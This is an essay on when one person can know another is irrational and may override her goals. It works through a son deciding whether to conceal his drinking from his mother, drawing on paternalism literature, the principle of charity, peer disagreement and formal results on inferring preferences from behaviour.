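# Judging Another Person's Rationality and Overriding Their Goals

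## The question and what a charge of irrationality claims

People sometimes act against what another person says they want because they believe that person is being irrational. A husband hides the sleeping pills from his depressed wife. A doctor keeps a diagnosis from a patient who, the doctor thinks, would only despair at it. Philosophers discuss such acts as paternalism, which means roughly interfering with people for their own good. Psychiatrists and courts face the same problem when a patient refuses treatment and somebody has to decide whether the refusal stands. Much of the writing on the subject concerns whether such interference is right. A more basic question is whether one person can know that another is being irrational, and know it well enough to justify acting on it.

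### Chocolate and two beers

Overriding someone's goals is easiest to justify when that person is a small child. If a five-year-old wants more chocolate than is good for her, her parents may refuse to buy it and throw out half of her Halloween sweets. Hardly anyone would call them tyrants, because a child that age can't be expected to foresee what the chocolate will do to her, or to stop eating it if she did. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that parents may restrict children because children lack some of the emotional and cognitive capacities needed for fully rational decisions, such as the ability to put off a pleasure. He makes this permission conditional, describing the restrictions as a wager by the parents that the child will one day see they were right.

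The next case has an adult in the child's place. A son and his mother have a flight in two hours and must leave for the airport now. She cannot drive, and there is no other transport. On the way out, he remembers that he has just drunk two beers. He thinks they will barely affect his driving, if at all. He knows that if he tells his mother, she will refuse to get in the car until he is completely sober, as she has before, and they will miss their flight. A close relative died in a drink-driving accident several years ago, and he thinks his mother has overreacted to drinking ever since. He considers not telling her.

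The son does have some evidence. She once rode with him contentedly after he warned her that he was short of sleep and might drive worse. Another time she refused because he had drunk a single cocktail, which he says hardly affected him. He concludes that her preferences are non-transitive, meaning that they run in a circle, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. A circle needs at least three preferences, and she has shown only two. She preferred riding with a tired driver to staying behind, and staying behind to riding with a driver who had had a cocktail. To complete the circle, she would also have to prefer the cocktail ride to the tired ride, and she has never said or shown that she does. The son assumes she does because he ranks the two dangers that way himself. Without that assumption, her choices fit a consistent dislike of riding with drivers who have been drinking,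 even if staying behind was equally bad for her both times.

A blunter reply is that the mother is irrational only on the son's self-serving account. He wants to catch a plane. He is the only witness to how little the cocktail affected him then and how little the beers affect him now, and he is testifying after drinking the beers. Much of his case against her is that she estimates the risk differently than he does.

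In a variant of the story, the mother is not flying. The son has promised to drive her back to her retirement home before his own flight, and he believes that keeping quiet now benefits only him. Some people will find this worse. Others may find it less insulting, since he is at least treating her as an opponent with her own purposes and not as a child. His opinion of her reasoning and his evidence for it are the same in both versions, but he might be permitted to keep quiet in one and not in the other. So whether he can judge her to be irrational is a separate question from whether he may act on that judgement, and he might not be permitted to keep quiet even if the judgement is correct.

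### Judges, choosers and overrides

The *judge* is whoever assesses another person's rationality and may act on the assessment. Here the judge is the son, and in other cases it is a parent, a doctor or a magistrate. The *chooser* is the person whose choice the judge assesses, here the mother. Her *stated preference* is what she says she wants, as distinct from what her son thinks she really wants. She says she does not want to ride with anyone who has been drinking. She does not know about today's beers, but her earlier refusals leave little doubt that her preference applies to them. To *override* a chooser is to stop her from getting what she says she wants. A judge can do this by force, as when parents take sweets out of a child's hands; by removing the option, as when they hide the chocolate; or by withholding information, as the son is thinking of doing.

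Withholding information can lower someone's chance of reaching their goals without their knowing, though it can look like the mildest of these because it leaves them free to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry describes the same effect in lies told for someone's benefit. A lie about how to reach their goals leaves them able to reflect on those goals but less likely to achieve them. If the mother gets into the car, she will have made a decision, but about a different journey from the one she is about to take.

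*Paternalism* is overriding a chooser for the chooser's own good. The encyclopedia entry gives three conditions: an act or omission by the judge interferes with the chooser's liberty or autonomy; the chooser has not consented; and the judge's only reason is a belief that it will make the chooser better off or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. Definitions differ over what counts as interference. In his early essay, Dworkin meant interference with liberty of action, mostly by law, and the son's silence would hardly qualify. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, also counts interference with a person's information, and the encyclopedia entry includes withholding information that the person has a right to have. Under the entry's wording, one must answer a moral question, such as whether a passenger has a right to know what her driver has drunk, before one can say whether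 withholding the information is paternalism.

The son may also fail the condition on motive, because he wants to catch the flight himself. If "only" is read strictly, his action would not count as paternalism, though the encyclopedia entry itself suggests that so strict a condition may be too strong. In the retirement-home variant, overriding his mother would clearly not be paternalistic.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines *soft paternalism* as the view that paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice of the restricted action was not substantially voluntary. The standard example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). An officer sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill argues that the officer may seize the man and turn him back. This hardly infringes the man's liberty, because liberty is doing what one wishes and he does not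 wish to fall into the water. If the man knows the bridge is unsafe and still means to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. *Hard paternalism* is the view that it is sometimes permissible to hold him even then. Mill adds that when there is only a danger of harm and no certainty, the person concerned must judge whether the risk is worth running. Drinking two beers would seem to carry only a danger of harm, so this limit would apply to it.

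Voluntariness comes in degrees, and the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, lists what reduces it: neurotic compulsion, misinformation, excitement, judgement clouded by something such as alcohol, and immature or defective powers of reasoning. To call himself a soft paternalist, a son would have to argue that grief has made his mother's refusal much less voluntary. But he is the one who has been drinking, and any misinformation would come from him. Feinberg adds that even a substantially non-voluntary choice deserves protection unless there is good reason to think it dangerous, so a drunk person may walk home along a safe road. If the mother knew her son had been drinking, she would choose to stay off the road, and the harm in that choice is a missed flight.

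### Four claims in one accusation

Someone who says "she's being irrational" to justify overriding a person's choice is making four claims, and the justification fails unless all four are true.

1. The goal claim: the chooser has a certain goal.
2. The mismatch claim: her choice serves that goal badly.
3. The cause claim: faulty reasoning produced the choice, and not different information or different values.
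4. The improvement claim: what the judge would do instead serves the goal better.

In the son's case, there are four claims. First, his mother wants to catch the plane and accepts the ordinary risks of the road to get there. Second, if she refuses to ride, she will miss the plane for no real gain in safety. Third, she would refuse because grief has distorted her sense of the danger. Fourth, if she rides with him uninformed, she will get what she wants. Any one of these claims can be false while the other three are true.

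Suppose the mother would rather miss ten flights than ever again sit beside a driver who has been drinking. Refusing still means missing the plane, she still overestimates the danger, and keeping quiet would still get her to the gate. But the son has judged her choice by a goal she does not have, or has only when nothing more important to her is at stake. His claim about her goal is wrong, so the other claims no longer count against her.

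The mismatch claim would fail if the flight were running three hours late, because she would lose almost nothing by waiting for him to sober up. She would still want to catch it, her fear would still be unreasonable, and leaving now would still get her there in a little more comfort, but her choice would serve her goal perfectly well. More worryingly, the beers may have affected him more than he feels. In that case, refusing is a good way to arrive alive, and both the mismatch claim and the improvement claim fail.

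The mother may be refusing because she is reasoning soundly from things her son does not know or has forgotten. Perhaps the driver who killed their relative had also drunk very little and felt fine. Perhaps when her son says "two beers", he has usually had four. A careful person with that evidence might well refuse. If he did have only two today and is fit to drive, she will miss her flight for nothing. Her reasoning will still have been good and the result unlucky, but to her son the choice will look just like an irrational one.

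Finally, the son's plan may be a bad one even if he is right about everything in his mother's mind. Suppose she smells the beer halfway to the airport and insists on getting out. They have then missed the plane anyway, they are standing beside a main road, and she will not believe him the next time he says he is sober. The improvement claim is about the judge's alternative as much as about the chooser. This is easy to overlook because a judge who has found a mistake tends to assume he also knows how to correct it. The claim also requires the son to compare his plan with his other options, including telling her and trying to persuade her.

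### Bad means and unwelcome goals

The goal claim matters so much because a choice can look foolish for two quite different reasons. The chooser may be going about her goal in the wrong way, or she may have a goal that the judge dislikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry marks the difference with two people at a window. One jumps because he believes he will float gently to the ground; the other jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A *weak* paternalist would restrain only the man who expects to float, who is mistaken about a fact. A *strong* paternalist is ready to correct people's ends as well. (This is a separate distinction from soft and hard, which turns on whether the chooser acts knowingly and voluntarily.)

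Three short conversations that Feinberg invents between a Dr Doe and a Mr Roe show how the two get mixed. In each, Roe wants a drug and Doe refuses because it will harm him. In one version, Roe answers that it will not. He is wrong about a medical fact, and if he acts on that error he will not be doing what he thinks he is doing. In another, he answers that he wants to be harmed. Feinberg finds this goal so odd that he would presume something has disturbed Roe's judgement, though Roe may try to convince an impartial panel otherwise. In the version Feinberg finds most troublesome, Roe grants that the drug is very likely to harm him but says that the pleasure is worth it. He has the facts right and his goal is common. He weighs pleasure and health differently from the doctor, which does not by itself show that he is irrational.

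People judging a risk from outside often face this difficulty. Feinberg lists five things to consider: how probable the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the risky act is to achieve its purpose, how much that purpose is worth to the person, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. The son could find figures on alcohol and crashes, and he knows the departure time, but he cannot look up how much the flight is worth to his mother compared with an hour of sitting rigid in the passenger seat. Feinberg calls this item "the intimately personal factor", the one that makes an outsider's verdict so hard to reach.

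Dworkin is inclined to think that the weights a person gives to different considerations can themselves be irrational. He imagines a motorist who knows the injury statistics and has ordinary plans for his life, but still says that the bother of fastening a seat belt outweighs the danger. Dworkin expects that there is an inconsistency in the man's reasoning, and that after a bad accident he would admit the bother had not been so bad. Dworkin also neglects his own seat belt, but he agrees with everyone else about the weights and fails to act on them. He finds the case for interfering stronger in his own situation, because it would not impose a foreign value on anyone. Ben-Moshe makes a related distinction between two standards for judging a person's values mistaken. One is in some sense her own, such as what she would think on fuller and more coherent reflection, and the other comes from outside,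 such as what most of her society believes.

The son would no doubt say that he is using his mother's own standard, and most people who judge someone else's rationality would say the same. That gives weight to Dworkin's warning that a dispute over what a rational person would accept may really be a disagreement about values. "She overestimates the danger" is a claim about how great the danger is and what she believes about it, while "she cares too much about the danger" is a claim about what matters. In an argument, people switch between the two without noticing.

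Different kinds of evidence bear on the four claims. A judge has to infer the chooser's goal from what she says and does, so the evidence on the goal claim includes formal results on inferring goals from behaviour and experiments on how far people assume that others share their preferences. The mismatch claim is largely a matter of ordinary fact, such as how two beers affect a driver in the son's case. Work on the cause claim includes philosophical arguments about what counts as faulty reasoning, experiments on how well people spot bias in one another, and clinical studies of whether assessors can tell if a patient is able to make a decision. Follow-up studies of people whom others overrode bear most directly on the improvement claim, since they can record how those people fared and what they thought of the override afterwards. Decision models help work out how sure a judge must be of these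 claims before an override does more good than harm. The son's other question, whether he may act on the judgement at all, needs moral argument.

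## Philosophical arguments on when a choice shows irrationality

To infer a chooser's goals from what she says and does, a judge has to assume something about how she reasons. Suppose a man carries an umbrella on a dry morning. The obvious explanation is that he expects rain and wants to stay dry, but his behaviour fits equally well if he wants to get soaked and believes that umbrellas attract rain. People ignore the second explanation because they assume he believes roughly what anyone in his place would believe and acts sensibly on it. A formal proof confirms that without some such assumption, behaviour fits almost any goal. This is a problem for anyone who wants to call a chooser irrational, because the judge needs the assumption to make the goal claim and then seems to withdraw it when he makes the cause claim.

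### The principle of charity

The philosopher W. V. Quine approached this problem by considering a linguist who studies a language no outsider knows. He thought she could find the word for "not" by looking for one that turns short sentences the speakers accept into sentences they reject. If a speaker later seems to accept both a sentence and its negation, she should suspect her translation, because it was based on what speakers accept and reject. Philosophers call this advice the *principle of charity*, which holds that beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. Donald Davidson went further and held that we cannot understand other people at all unless we count them right about most things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* entry divides his principle into coherence, which concerns whether a person's beliefs fit together, and correspondence,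 which concerns whether they are true.

Daniel Dennett made rationality part of what it means to have beliefs. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as an agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its senses and history, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then asks what it would be rational for it to do. If someone sincerely asserts two things that contradict each other, Dennett thinks there is no coherent way to describe what that person believes. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, points out that on this view anything that infers irrationally has no beliefs, and so does not infer at all, since inferring means forming new beliefs. No experiment could then show that people reason irrationally. Nor could a son be right that his mother's choice is irrational, because if she were irrational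 she would have no goal for the choice to serve badly.

Stich rejects this because people describe one another's mistakes all the time. One of his examples is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half masked, and asked which masks they must remove to learn whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right, because a circle behind the second card's mask would break the rule. Five of 128 university students got it right. Many people chose only the card with the circle on the left. Some then removed the masks from both correct cards, saw that the one they had left out broke the rule, and still insisted that they had not needed to look at it. It would be odd to say that they had no beliefs about the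 cards, since they understood the question and argued for their answer.

In Stich's view, when we say what people believe, we assume only that they resemble us in relevant ways. We can understand people who make mistakes we can imagine making, but we become unsure what they believe when we cannot imagine making the same error. This should worry a judge who has little in common with the chooser, because reasoning he cannot follow may be sound and based on experiences he has not had.

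How charitable should a judge be, then? Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five rules, from the mildest to the strictest:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't favour that interpretation in advance over others.
3. Don't judge people irrational without an account, backed by evidence, of what they are doing instead of following the standard.
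4. Judge them irrational only on overwhelming evidence.
5. Never judge them irrational.

They reject the two strictest rules because whether people reason badly is a question of fact, and these rules would largely prevent anyone from finding out. If a translation of "not" has worked in hundreds of sentences, one contradiction is no reason to abandon it. The philosopher Hegel wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He used the ordinary German words and was deliberately challenging the law of contradiction, so a translator who made him consistent would misreport him.

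The principle of charity therefore rules out something like wholesale irrationality. If nothing the mother said or did made sense, her son would have no grounds for saying that she wanted to catch a plane. The principle still allows for a particular mistake by someone who otherwise makes sense. Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, doubts that the principle rules out even wholesale irrationality, arguing that a mind could contain modules too irrational for the principle to apply.

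Thagard and Nisbett defend the third rule. To satisfy it, the son would have to say what his mother is doing instead of weighing the risk properly, and have evidence that she is doing it. She might, for example, be judging the risk by how vividly she remembers the crash. They add that irrationality is harder to show in a choice than in an inference. One can examine an inference by looking at the rule and the information behind it, but a choice may rest on a great many beliefs and desires, any of which might justify it. When people bet badly in experiments, their defenders sometimes suggest that they were betting for amusement. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this may be so, but they require evidence for it too.

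Dennett also argues from evolution that natural selection favours creatures with true beliefs, so it must have given us rational ways of forming them. Stich answers with experiments by John Garcia, whose team gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After one episode the rats avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that food causes fewer than half of wild rats' illnesses, in which case rats that blame food would usually be wrong. Selection could still favour the habit, because eating poison harms a rat far more than avoiding a safe food does. The same might be true of a passenger who refuses every driver who has had a drink. She will turn down many safe journeys, but the rule may still serve her well, so her false alarms alone would not show that she reasons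 badly.

### Whether experiments can show that people are irrational

In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments cannot show people to be irrational. He accepted that people make mistakes, but claimed that these mistakes never reveal a fault in their underlying ability to reason.

As Stich sets out the argument, theorists of good reasoning start from people's untutored judgements about which inferences are right and look for the simplest principles that fit most of them. Psychologists describing people's ability to reason start from the same judgements and use the same method. Both must arrive at the same principles, so people's ability to reason always matches the standard for good reasoning. Any errors people make are errors of performance, like slips of the tongue by someone who knows the grammar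 of her language perfectly well.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* (1981) printed Cohen's paper with 29 commentaries, including ones by Wason and by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments on errors of judgement are among the best known. Stich later replied that the comparison with grammar undermines Cohen's argument. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and nobody asks which is correct. If people also differ in their underlying ability to reason, Cohen has several standards and no way to choose between them. He could say that each person's own standard is right for that person, but then stupid inferences would be correct for anyone disposed to make them. He would also have trouble adopting the majority's standard, because most people probably overlook regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and they reason badly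 when they do.

Thagard and Nisbett object that standards of reasoning improve. Logic and statistics are better than they were 400 years ago, although English grammar is not. Students with no training in statistics vary widely in how well they reason about chance in everyday situations, and training helps them. People's intuitions can suggest a standard, and a better theory can later correct those intuitions.

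These replies show that the argument does not prove that experiments must fail, but they do not entitle a judge to use his own intuitions as the standard. Stich suggests that we actually judge an inference by whether experts in the relevant kind of reasoning accept it. On that basis, a statistician can overrule most of the public about regression to the mean. But a son has no comparable expertise about his mother's fears, nor does a doctor about how much a patient should value an extra year of life.

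### Other explanations for an apparent error

A person's mistake may have an explanation other than irrationality. Hitchcock (2000), reviewing research by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, describes four that critics of the reasoning experiments have offered. The person may have had a brief lapse of attention or memory, or may lack the mental capacity the task requires. The experimenter may be judging the answer by the wrong norm. Or the person may have understood the task differently and given a good answer to the question they thought they were asked.

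Someone judging a choice outside the laboratory can check for each of these. Suppose a woman helps her father with his bills and finds that he pays £9 a month to insure a washing machine that would cost £350 to replace. He has paid £432 over four years, and the machine has never broken down. She thinks this is irrational and is tempted to cancel the policy without telling him.

The daughter should find out whether her father's choice was a slip. Perhaps he ticked a box by accident, or forgot that the policy renews itself. If he says "cancel it" as soon as she mentions it, she has nothing to override. A slip should also not keep recurring, and Stanovich and West used this idea to test whether reasoning errors are just slips. Hitchcock reports that they gave the same people four kinds of reasoning test. If all mistakes were random slips, someone who did badly on one test would be no more likely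 to do badly on another. Scores were modestly correlated for all but one pair of tests, so at least some of the errors were not slips. This result is about groups, so to learn about her father, the daughter has to see whether he makes the same choice again when he is paying attention.

If he does, the arithmetic may be too hard for him to do in his head. She can write the payments next to the price of a new machine and show him. If he then changes his mind, seeing the figures written down was enough help, and he didn't need a guardian.

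He may look at the figures and keep the policy. Her norm, that he should minimise what he can expect to pay, suits someone with savings. If he has none, a sudden bill for £350 could mean borrowing at a high rate or going without a machine, and it is reasonable to pay extra to avoid that. Stanovich and West looked for signs of a wrong norm by asking whether more able people reject it. In one problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and the one ill person will test positive, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 2% chance of having the disease. Students who answered above 90% had higher cognitive ability scores than those who answered near 2%. This result is a reason to ask how the higher-scoring students understood the problem, but it hardly casts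 doubt on the arithmetic.

The daughter should also ask her father what he thinks he is buying. He may say that the policy also covers his boiler. Or he may be paying for a phone number that a person answers and an engineer who will come out, in which case the price of a new machine is the wrong comparison.

If he has the figures, has savings, wants nothing from the policy except to save money, and keeps paying anyway, her case is much stronger. She could keep inventing excuses for him indefinitely. Kahneman joked in 1981 that defenders of human rationality have a kit of excuses, one of which is sure to work. But under the third rule of charity, excuses and diagnoses both count only if there is some evidence for them.

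### When the evidence is that she disagrees

Whether the son may treat his mother's higher estimate of the risk as a sign of faulty reasoning depends on what either of them can learn from the disagreement. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends a principle he calls *independence*, on which someone deciding how much weight to give another person's opinion should assess that opinion without relying on the reasoning behind his own. Otherwise he could dismiss anyone, even a roomful of experts, by saying that since he is right, they must be wrong.

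In Christensen's standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, adding a 20% tip and rounding up to the nearest dollar. One gets $43 and the other $45. In past disagreements, a calculator has shown each of them to be right equally often, and neither is more tired or has drunk more than the other tonight. The friend who got $43 should think the two answers about equally likely. Adam Elga's *equal weight view* generalises this to the principle that if you had good reason to consider someone as reliable as yourself, you should give her opinion as much weight as your own.

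Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference in a disagreement neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% probability for some claim. One person, Right, assigns it 20%, and another, Wrong, assigns it 80%. If they split the difference, both arrive at 50%, although only Wrong misread the evidence. Kelly finds it implausible that they should have to move equally far, and thinks Right should end up below 50%.

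Christensen agrees that a bystander who saw the evidence and both opinions should end up below 50%. But Right cannot count her own opinion as further evidence that it is correct, because that opinion is what needs checking. He compares her to a volunteer in a drug trial who has a 50% chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. Anyone else solving the same problem can ignore the pill, but the volunteer must allow for its possible effect on him, however clear-headed he feels. The son is in much the same position, since he is assessing the effects of two beers after drinking them.

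Even if Kelly's view is correct, it would not help the son much. It lets Right keep more of her confidence because she did in fact reason well, but Wrong is just as sure that he reasoned well too. So a judge needs something besides his own conviction to tell which of the two he is.

In a more extreme version of the restaurant case, the first friend works the sum out on paper, checks it, and repeats it several ways on a reliable calculator. He gets $43 every time. The other friend appears to do the same, but she announces $45. Most people think the first friend may keep his answer, and the philosophers Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey take this as evidence against independence. Christensen replies that he can keep it without breaking the principle. Two people who check so carefully almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened. One of them may be joking, lying,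 or too drunk to follow the steps. He can rule out most of these for himself but not for her. This reasoning doesn't rely on his answer of $43, and he could have gone through it before the bill arrived. When both do the sum once in their heads, the most likely explanation is an ordinary slip, which he cannot rule out for himself.

The Independence principle is still disputed. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers new counterexamples and a revised principle meant to avoid them. In *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, Brauer points out that the principle is ambiguous. It might exclude only the original reasoning, or every repetition of it as well. On the stricter reading, adding up the bill again in the same way would not help.

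A judge can learn more from repeated disagreements than from a single one. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time and that the rest, from a bad publisher, are right 1% of the time. You are almost certain that yours is good. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one yes-or-no question, your confidence in your answer should fall from 98% to about 60%, assuming that the books' errors are independent. If it contradicts yours on 17 unrelated questions, the stranger almost certainly has a bad almanac, and you can go back to trusting your own. The mother's refusals to ride with drivers who have been drinking, however, all concern one subject. Her son would have a better reason to doubt her if she also got dates, bills and the doses of her medicines wrong.

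A chooser may dispute nearly everything the judge believes, including that the judge is sane. Christensen's example is a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded. If the judge had to prove himself more reliable on grounds the man accepts, he could never dismiss him. Christensen therefore requires a judge to revise his beliefs only to the extent that he has reasons, independent of the dispute, to think the other person equally reliable. The judge has few such reasons to trust the man in the hat, but the son has many to trust his mother. Leaving aside the disputed risk, he knows that she is sober, understands the question, and has far less interest than he does in believing the drive is safe, so he should move his estimate of the danger towards hers.

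If the son does have good independent grounds for keeping his estimate, he could say that his mother is probably wrong about the danger, but that wouldn't show she is irrational. Similarly, the friend who got $45 may have made a slip or a joke. To show that his mother's reasoning is at fault, the son would need evidence about how she reached her estimate, such as whether she ignores crash figures that she accepts as accurate. He could check his own condition with a breathalyser. Measuring how often people in his position are right about someone else's reasoning would take a record of many such judgements, checked against something other than the judge's opinion.

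## Formal results on inferring goals and errors from behaviour

Suppose the son had more to go on than a couple of car journeys: he knew what his mother would do in every situation she could face, and what would follow from each choice. He still could not work out from this alone what she wants or where she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying machines that learn people's preferences by watching them, but the proof applies to any observer.

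### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The *reward function*, R, is what she wants, and it gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The *planner*, p, is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her reasoning errors. Together they produce her *policy*, π, which is what she does in each situation:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R, which is like trying to work out two numbers from their sum alone.

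Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy, and this is the whole proof. The mother's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting to live to a hundred, wanting to die tonight, or caring only about something unrelated to her own life. Similarly, for any planner that could produce her behaviour, however foolish, there is a reward function that would lead it to do so.

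Asking her what she wants does not solve this problem, because her answer is also behaviour and π already includes it. Under some planners, she would say the opposite of what she wants.

An observer who tried to help her knowing only her behaviour could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm as *regret*, the gap between the best result she could have had and the one she gets. Using a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the observer does, there is a reward function consistent with her behaviour under which her regret is at least half the worst possible.

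### Why the simplest explanation is no help

The obvious reply is that the pigeon theory is absurdly complicated. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists cope by preferring simple ones, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. They then describe three pairs that fit any policy whatever:

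- She wants nothing. Every action scores 0, and her planner produces her policy anyway.
- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. The action she takes always scores 1, every other action scores 0, and her planner picks the highest score.
- She is perfectly irrational and hates everything she does. The action she takes always scores −1, every other action scores 0, and her planner picks the lowest score.

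Nobody would accept any of these three pairs of planner and reward function as a description of a real person, but all three are almost as short as a pair can be. Running a pair's planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy, and each of these three is the policy with a few lines of code added.

Preferring simpler theories also fails to separate a sensible account of someone from its exact opposite. If the son's best theory is that his mother wants to arrive alive and is fairly good at planning for it, he can build the opposite theory by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner treat each reward as its negative. In the new theory, she wants to die on the road but plans so badly that she takes every precaution against it. Both theories predict the same behaviour, and the new one's program is barely longer.

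These results require that the programming language can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. Otherwise, someone could rig a language so that a single symbol stood for the sensible theory, making that theory the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and sketch a proof that the problem remains.

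They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible theories are longer than the three silly ones. Their support is mostly informal arguments, since anyone who could define "sensible" precisely would have almost solved the problem. One argument concerns anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence what people will pay for something. A full account of a person has to include how strongly the number affects her, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people's standards of rationality shift. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle about gambles. The respondents disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The last argument is that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

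The main conclusion holds even if the conjecture is false, because the silly pairs are already among the shortest possible, and a sensible theory could at best be about as short. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer.

### Why people still agree about who is irrational

People often agree when they judge someone irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by arguing that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These *normative assumptions*, as the paper calls them, can't be derived from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone, so people must already hold them when they interpret behaviour. The principle of charity would be one example.

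Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, list some assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, such as that a red-faced man shouting insults at you is probably angry and that this is not a good thing. Other assumptions settle conflicts within a person, for instance by ranking moral values above matters of taste. Others idealise the person by supposing that she would want to be rid of her unconscious prejudices and fears. The son needs something like this last assumption to set aside his mother's fear of drivers who drink. She might not accept it, because she may think her fear is a proper response to what happened to her relative.

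The son's sister may agree with him that their mother is being irrational. But if they grew up with the same assumptions, her agreement adds little evidence that he is right, because those assumptions could explain why they agree. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

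Looking inside the planner might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by losing and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The call is the same either way, but the calculation behind it is different, so someone who could read the calculation might learn which goal she has. They would first need to know what each step stood for, which is hard in a program and much harder in a brain. In practice, we would watch Alice play other hands and use more assumptions to interpret them.

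### Three readings of one refusal

The mother accepted a ride from a tired driver and refused one from a driver who had drunk a cocktail. These choices alone reveal little about her goals or errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she would lose 10 points by staying behind and 10,000 in a crash. She puts the risk of a crash with the tired driver at 6 in 10,000, an expected loss of 6 points, so she takes that ride. The son thinks the risk after one cocktail was only 3 in 10,000, which would make the expected loss 3 points. At least three accounts of her explain why she refused that ride.

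| Reading | How the cocktail ride comes to cost 15 points in her mind | Effect on her of riding without knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | Her evidence supports a risk of 3 in 10,000, but the memory of the crash makes it feel five times as likely | 7 points better off than staying |
| Different belief | She has good evidence that the risk with this driver is 15 in 10,000 | 5 points worse off, if her evidence is right |
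| Different value | She puts the risk at 3 in 10,000, but sitting beside a driver who has been drinking is worth another 12 points to her to avoid | 5 points worse off |

Her behaviour is identical in all three cases, but keeping quiet helps her in only one. The last row assumes that the ride is bad for her even if she never finds out about the drink. Someone who thinks that only what she notices can harm her would fill in that cell differently, so even scoring the outcome requires an assumption about what she values.

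The son could gather more evidence, for example by showing her crash figures for drivers with his blood alcohol level, from a source she trusts. If she then agreed to ride, she had probably refused because she was mistaken about the risk. If she accepted the figures and still refused, he would have to decide whether her refusal came from an error or a value, perhaps by asking whether she wishes she could stop being afraid. Taking her answer at face value requires another assumption about her planner, that she reasons better when reflecting at the kitchen table than when standing beside the car. That assumption may well be true.

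In all three readings, the tired ride loses 6 points, staying loses 10 and the cocktail ride loses 15. This ranking is consistent, so none of the readings requires the circular preferences that the son accused her of.

### Testing for consistency

Economists can test for circular preferences without first deciding what people ought to want. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If she later buys the second basket when the first would have cost less, her choices conflict. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out such conflicts, including those that involve a chain of several baskets. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of choices obeys the axiom, some utility function explains them all, meaning that one can score the baskets so that she always picks the highest-scoring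 one she can afford.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues used this to test 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing points between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. Giving up a point in one account added more or less than one point to the other, at a rate that changed from one choice to the next. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 rounds at random and paid €0.25 for each point won.

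Suppose in one round a participant can have up to 100 points in account X, or up to 50 in account Y, or any mixture on the straight line between. She takes 20 in X and 40 in Y. In another round the limits are swapped, and she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y. In each round, she could have chosen the other round's mixture and had a fifth of her budget left. If more points are always better, no single way of scoring the mixtures can explain both choices.

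A perfectly consistent person scores 1 on the measure that Choi and colleagues used. The woman in this example would score 0.8, because her budgets would have to shrink by 20% before the conflict disappeared. The average participant scored 0.881. Participants who were younger, more educated or had high incomes scored higher on average, and men scored slightly higher than women. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014). This association remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and several other possible explanations, which suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, although it does not show that inconsistency made anyone poorer.

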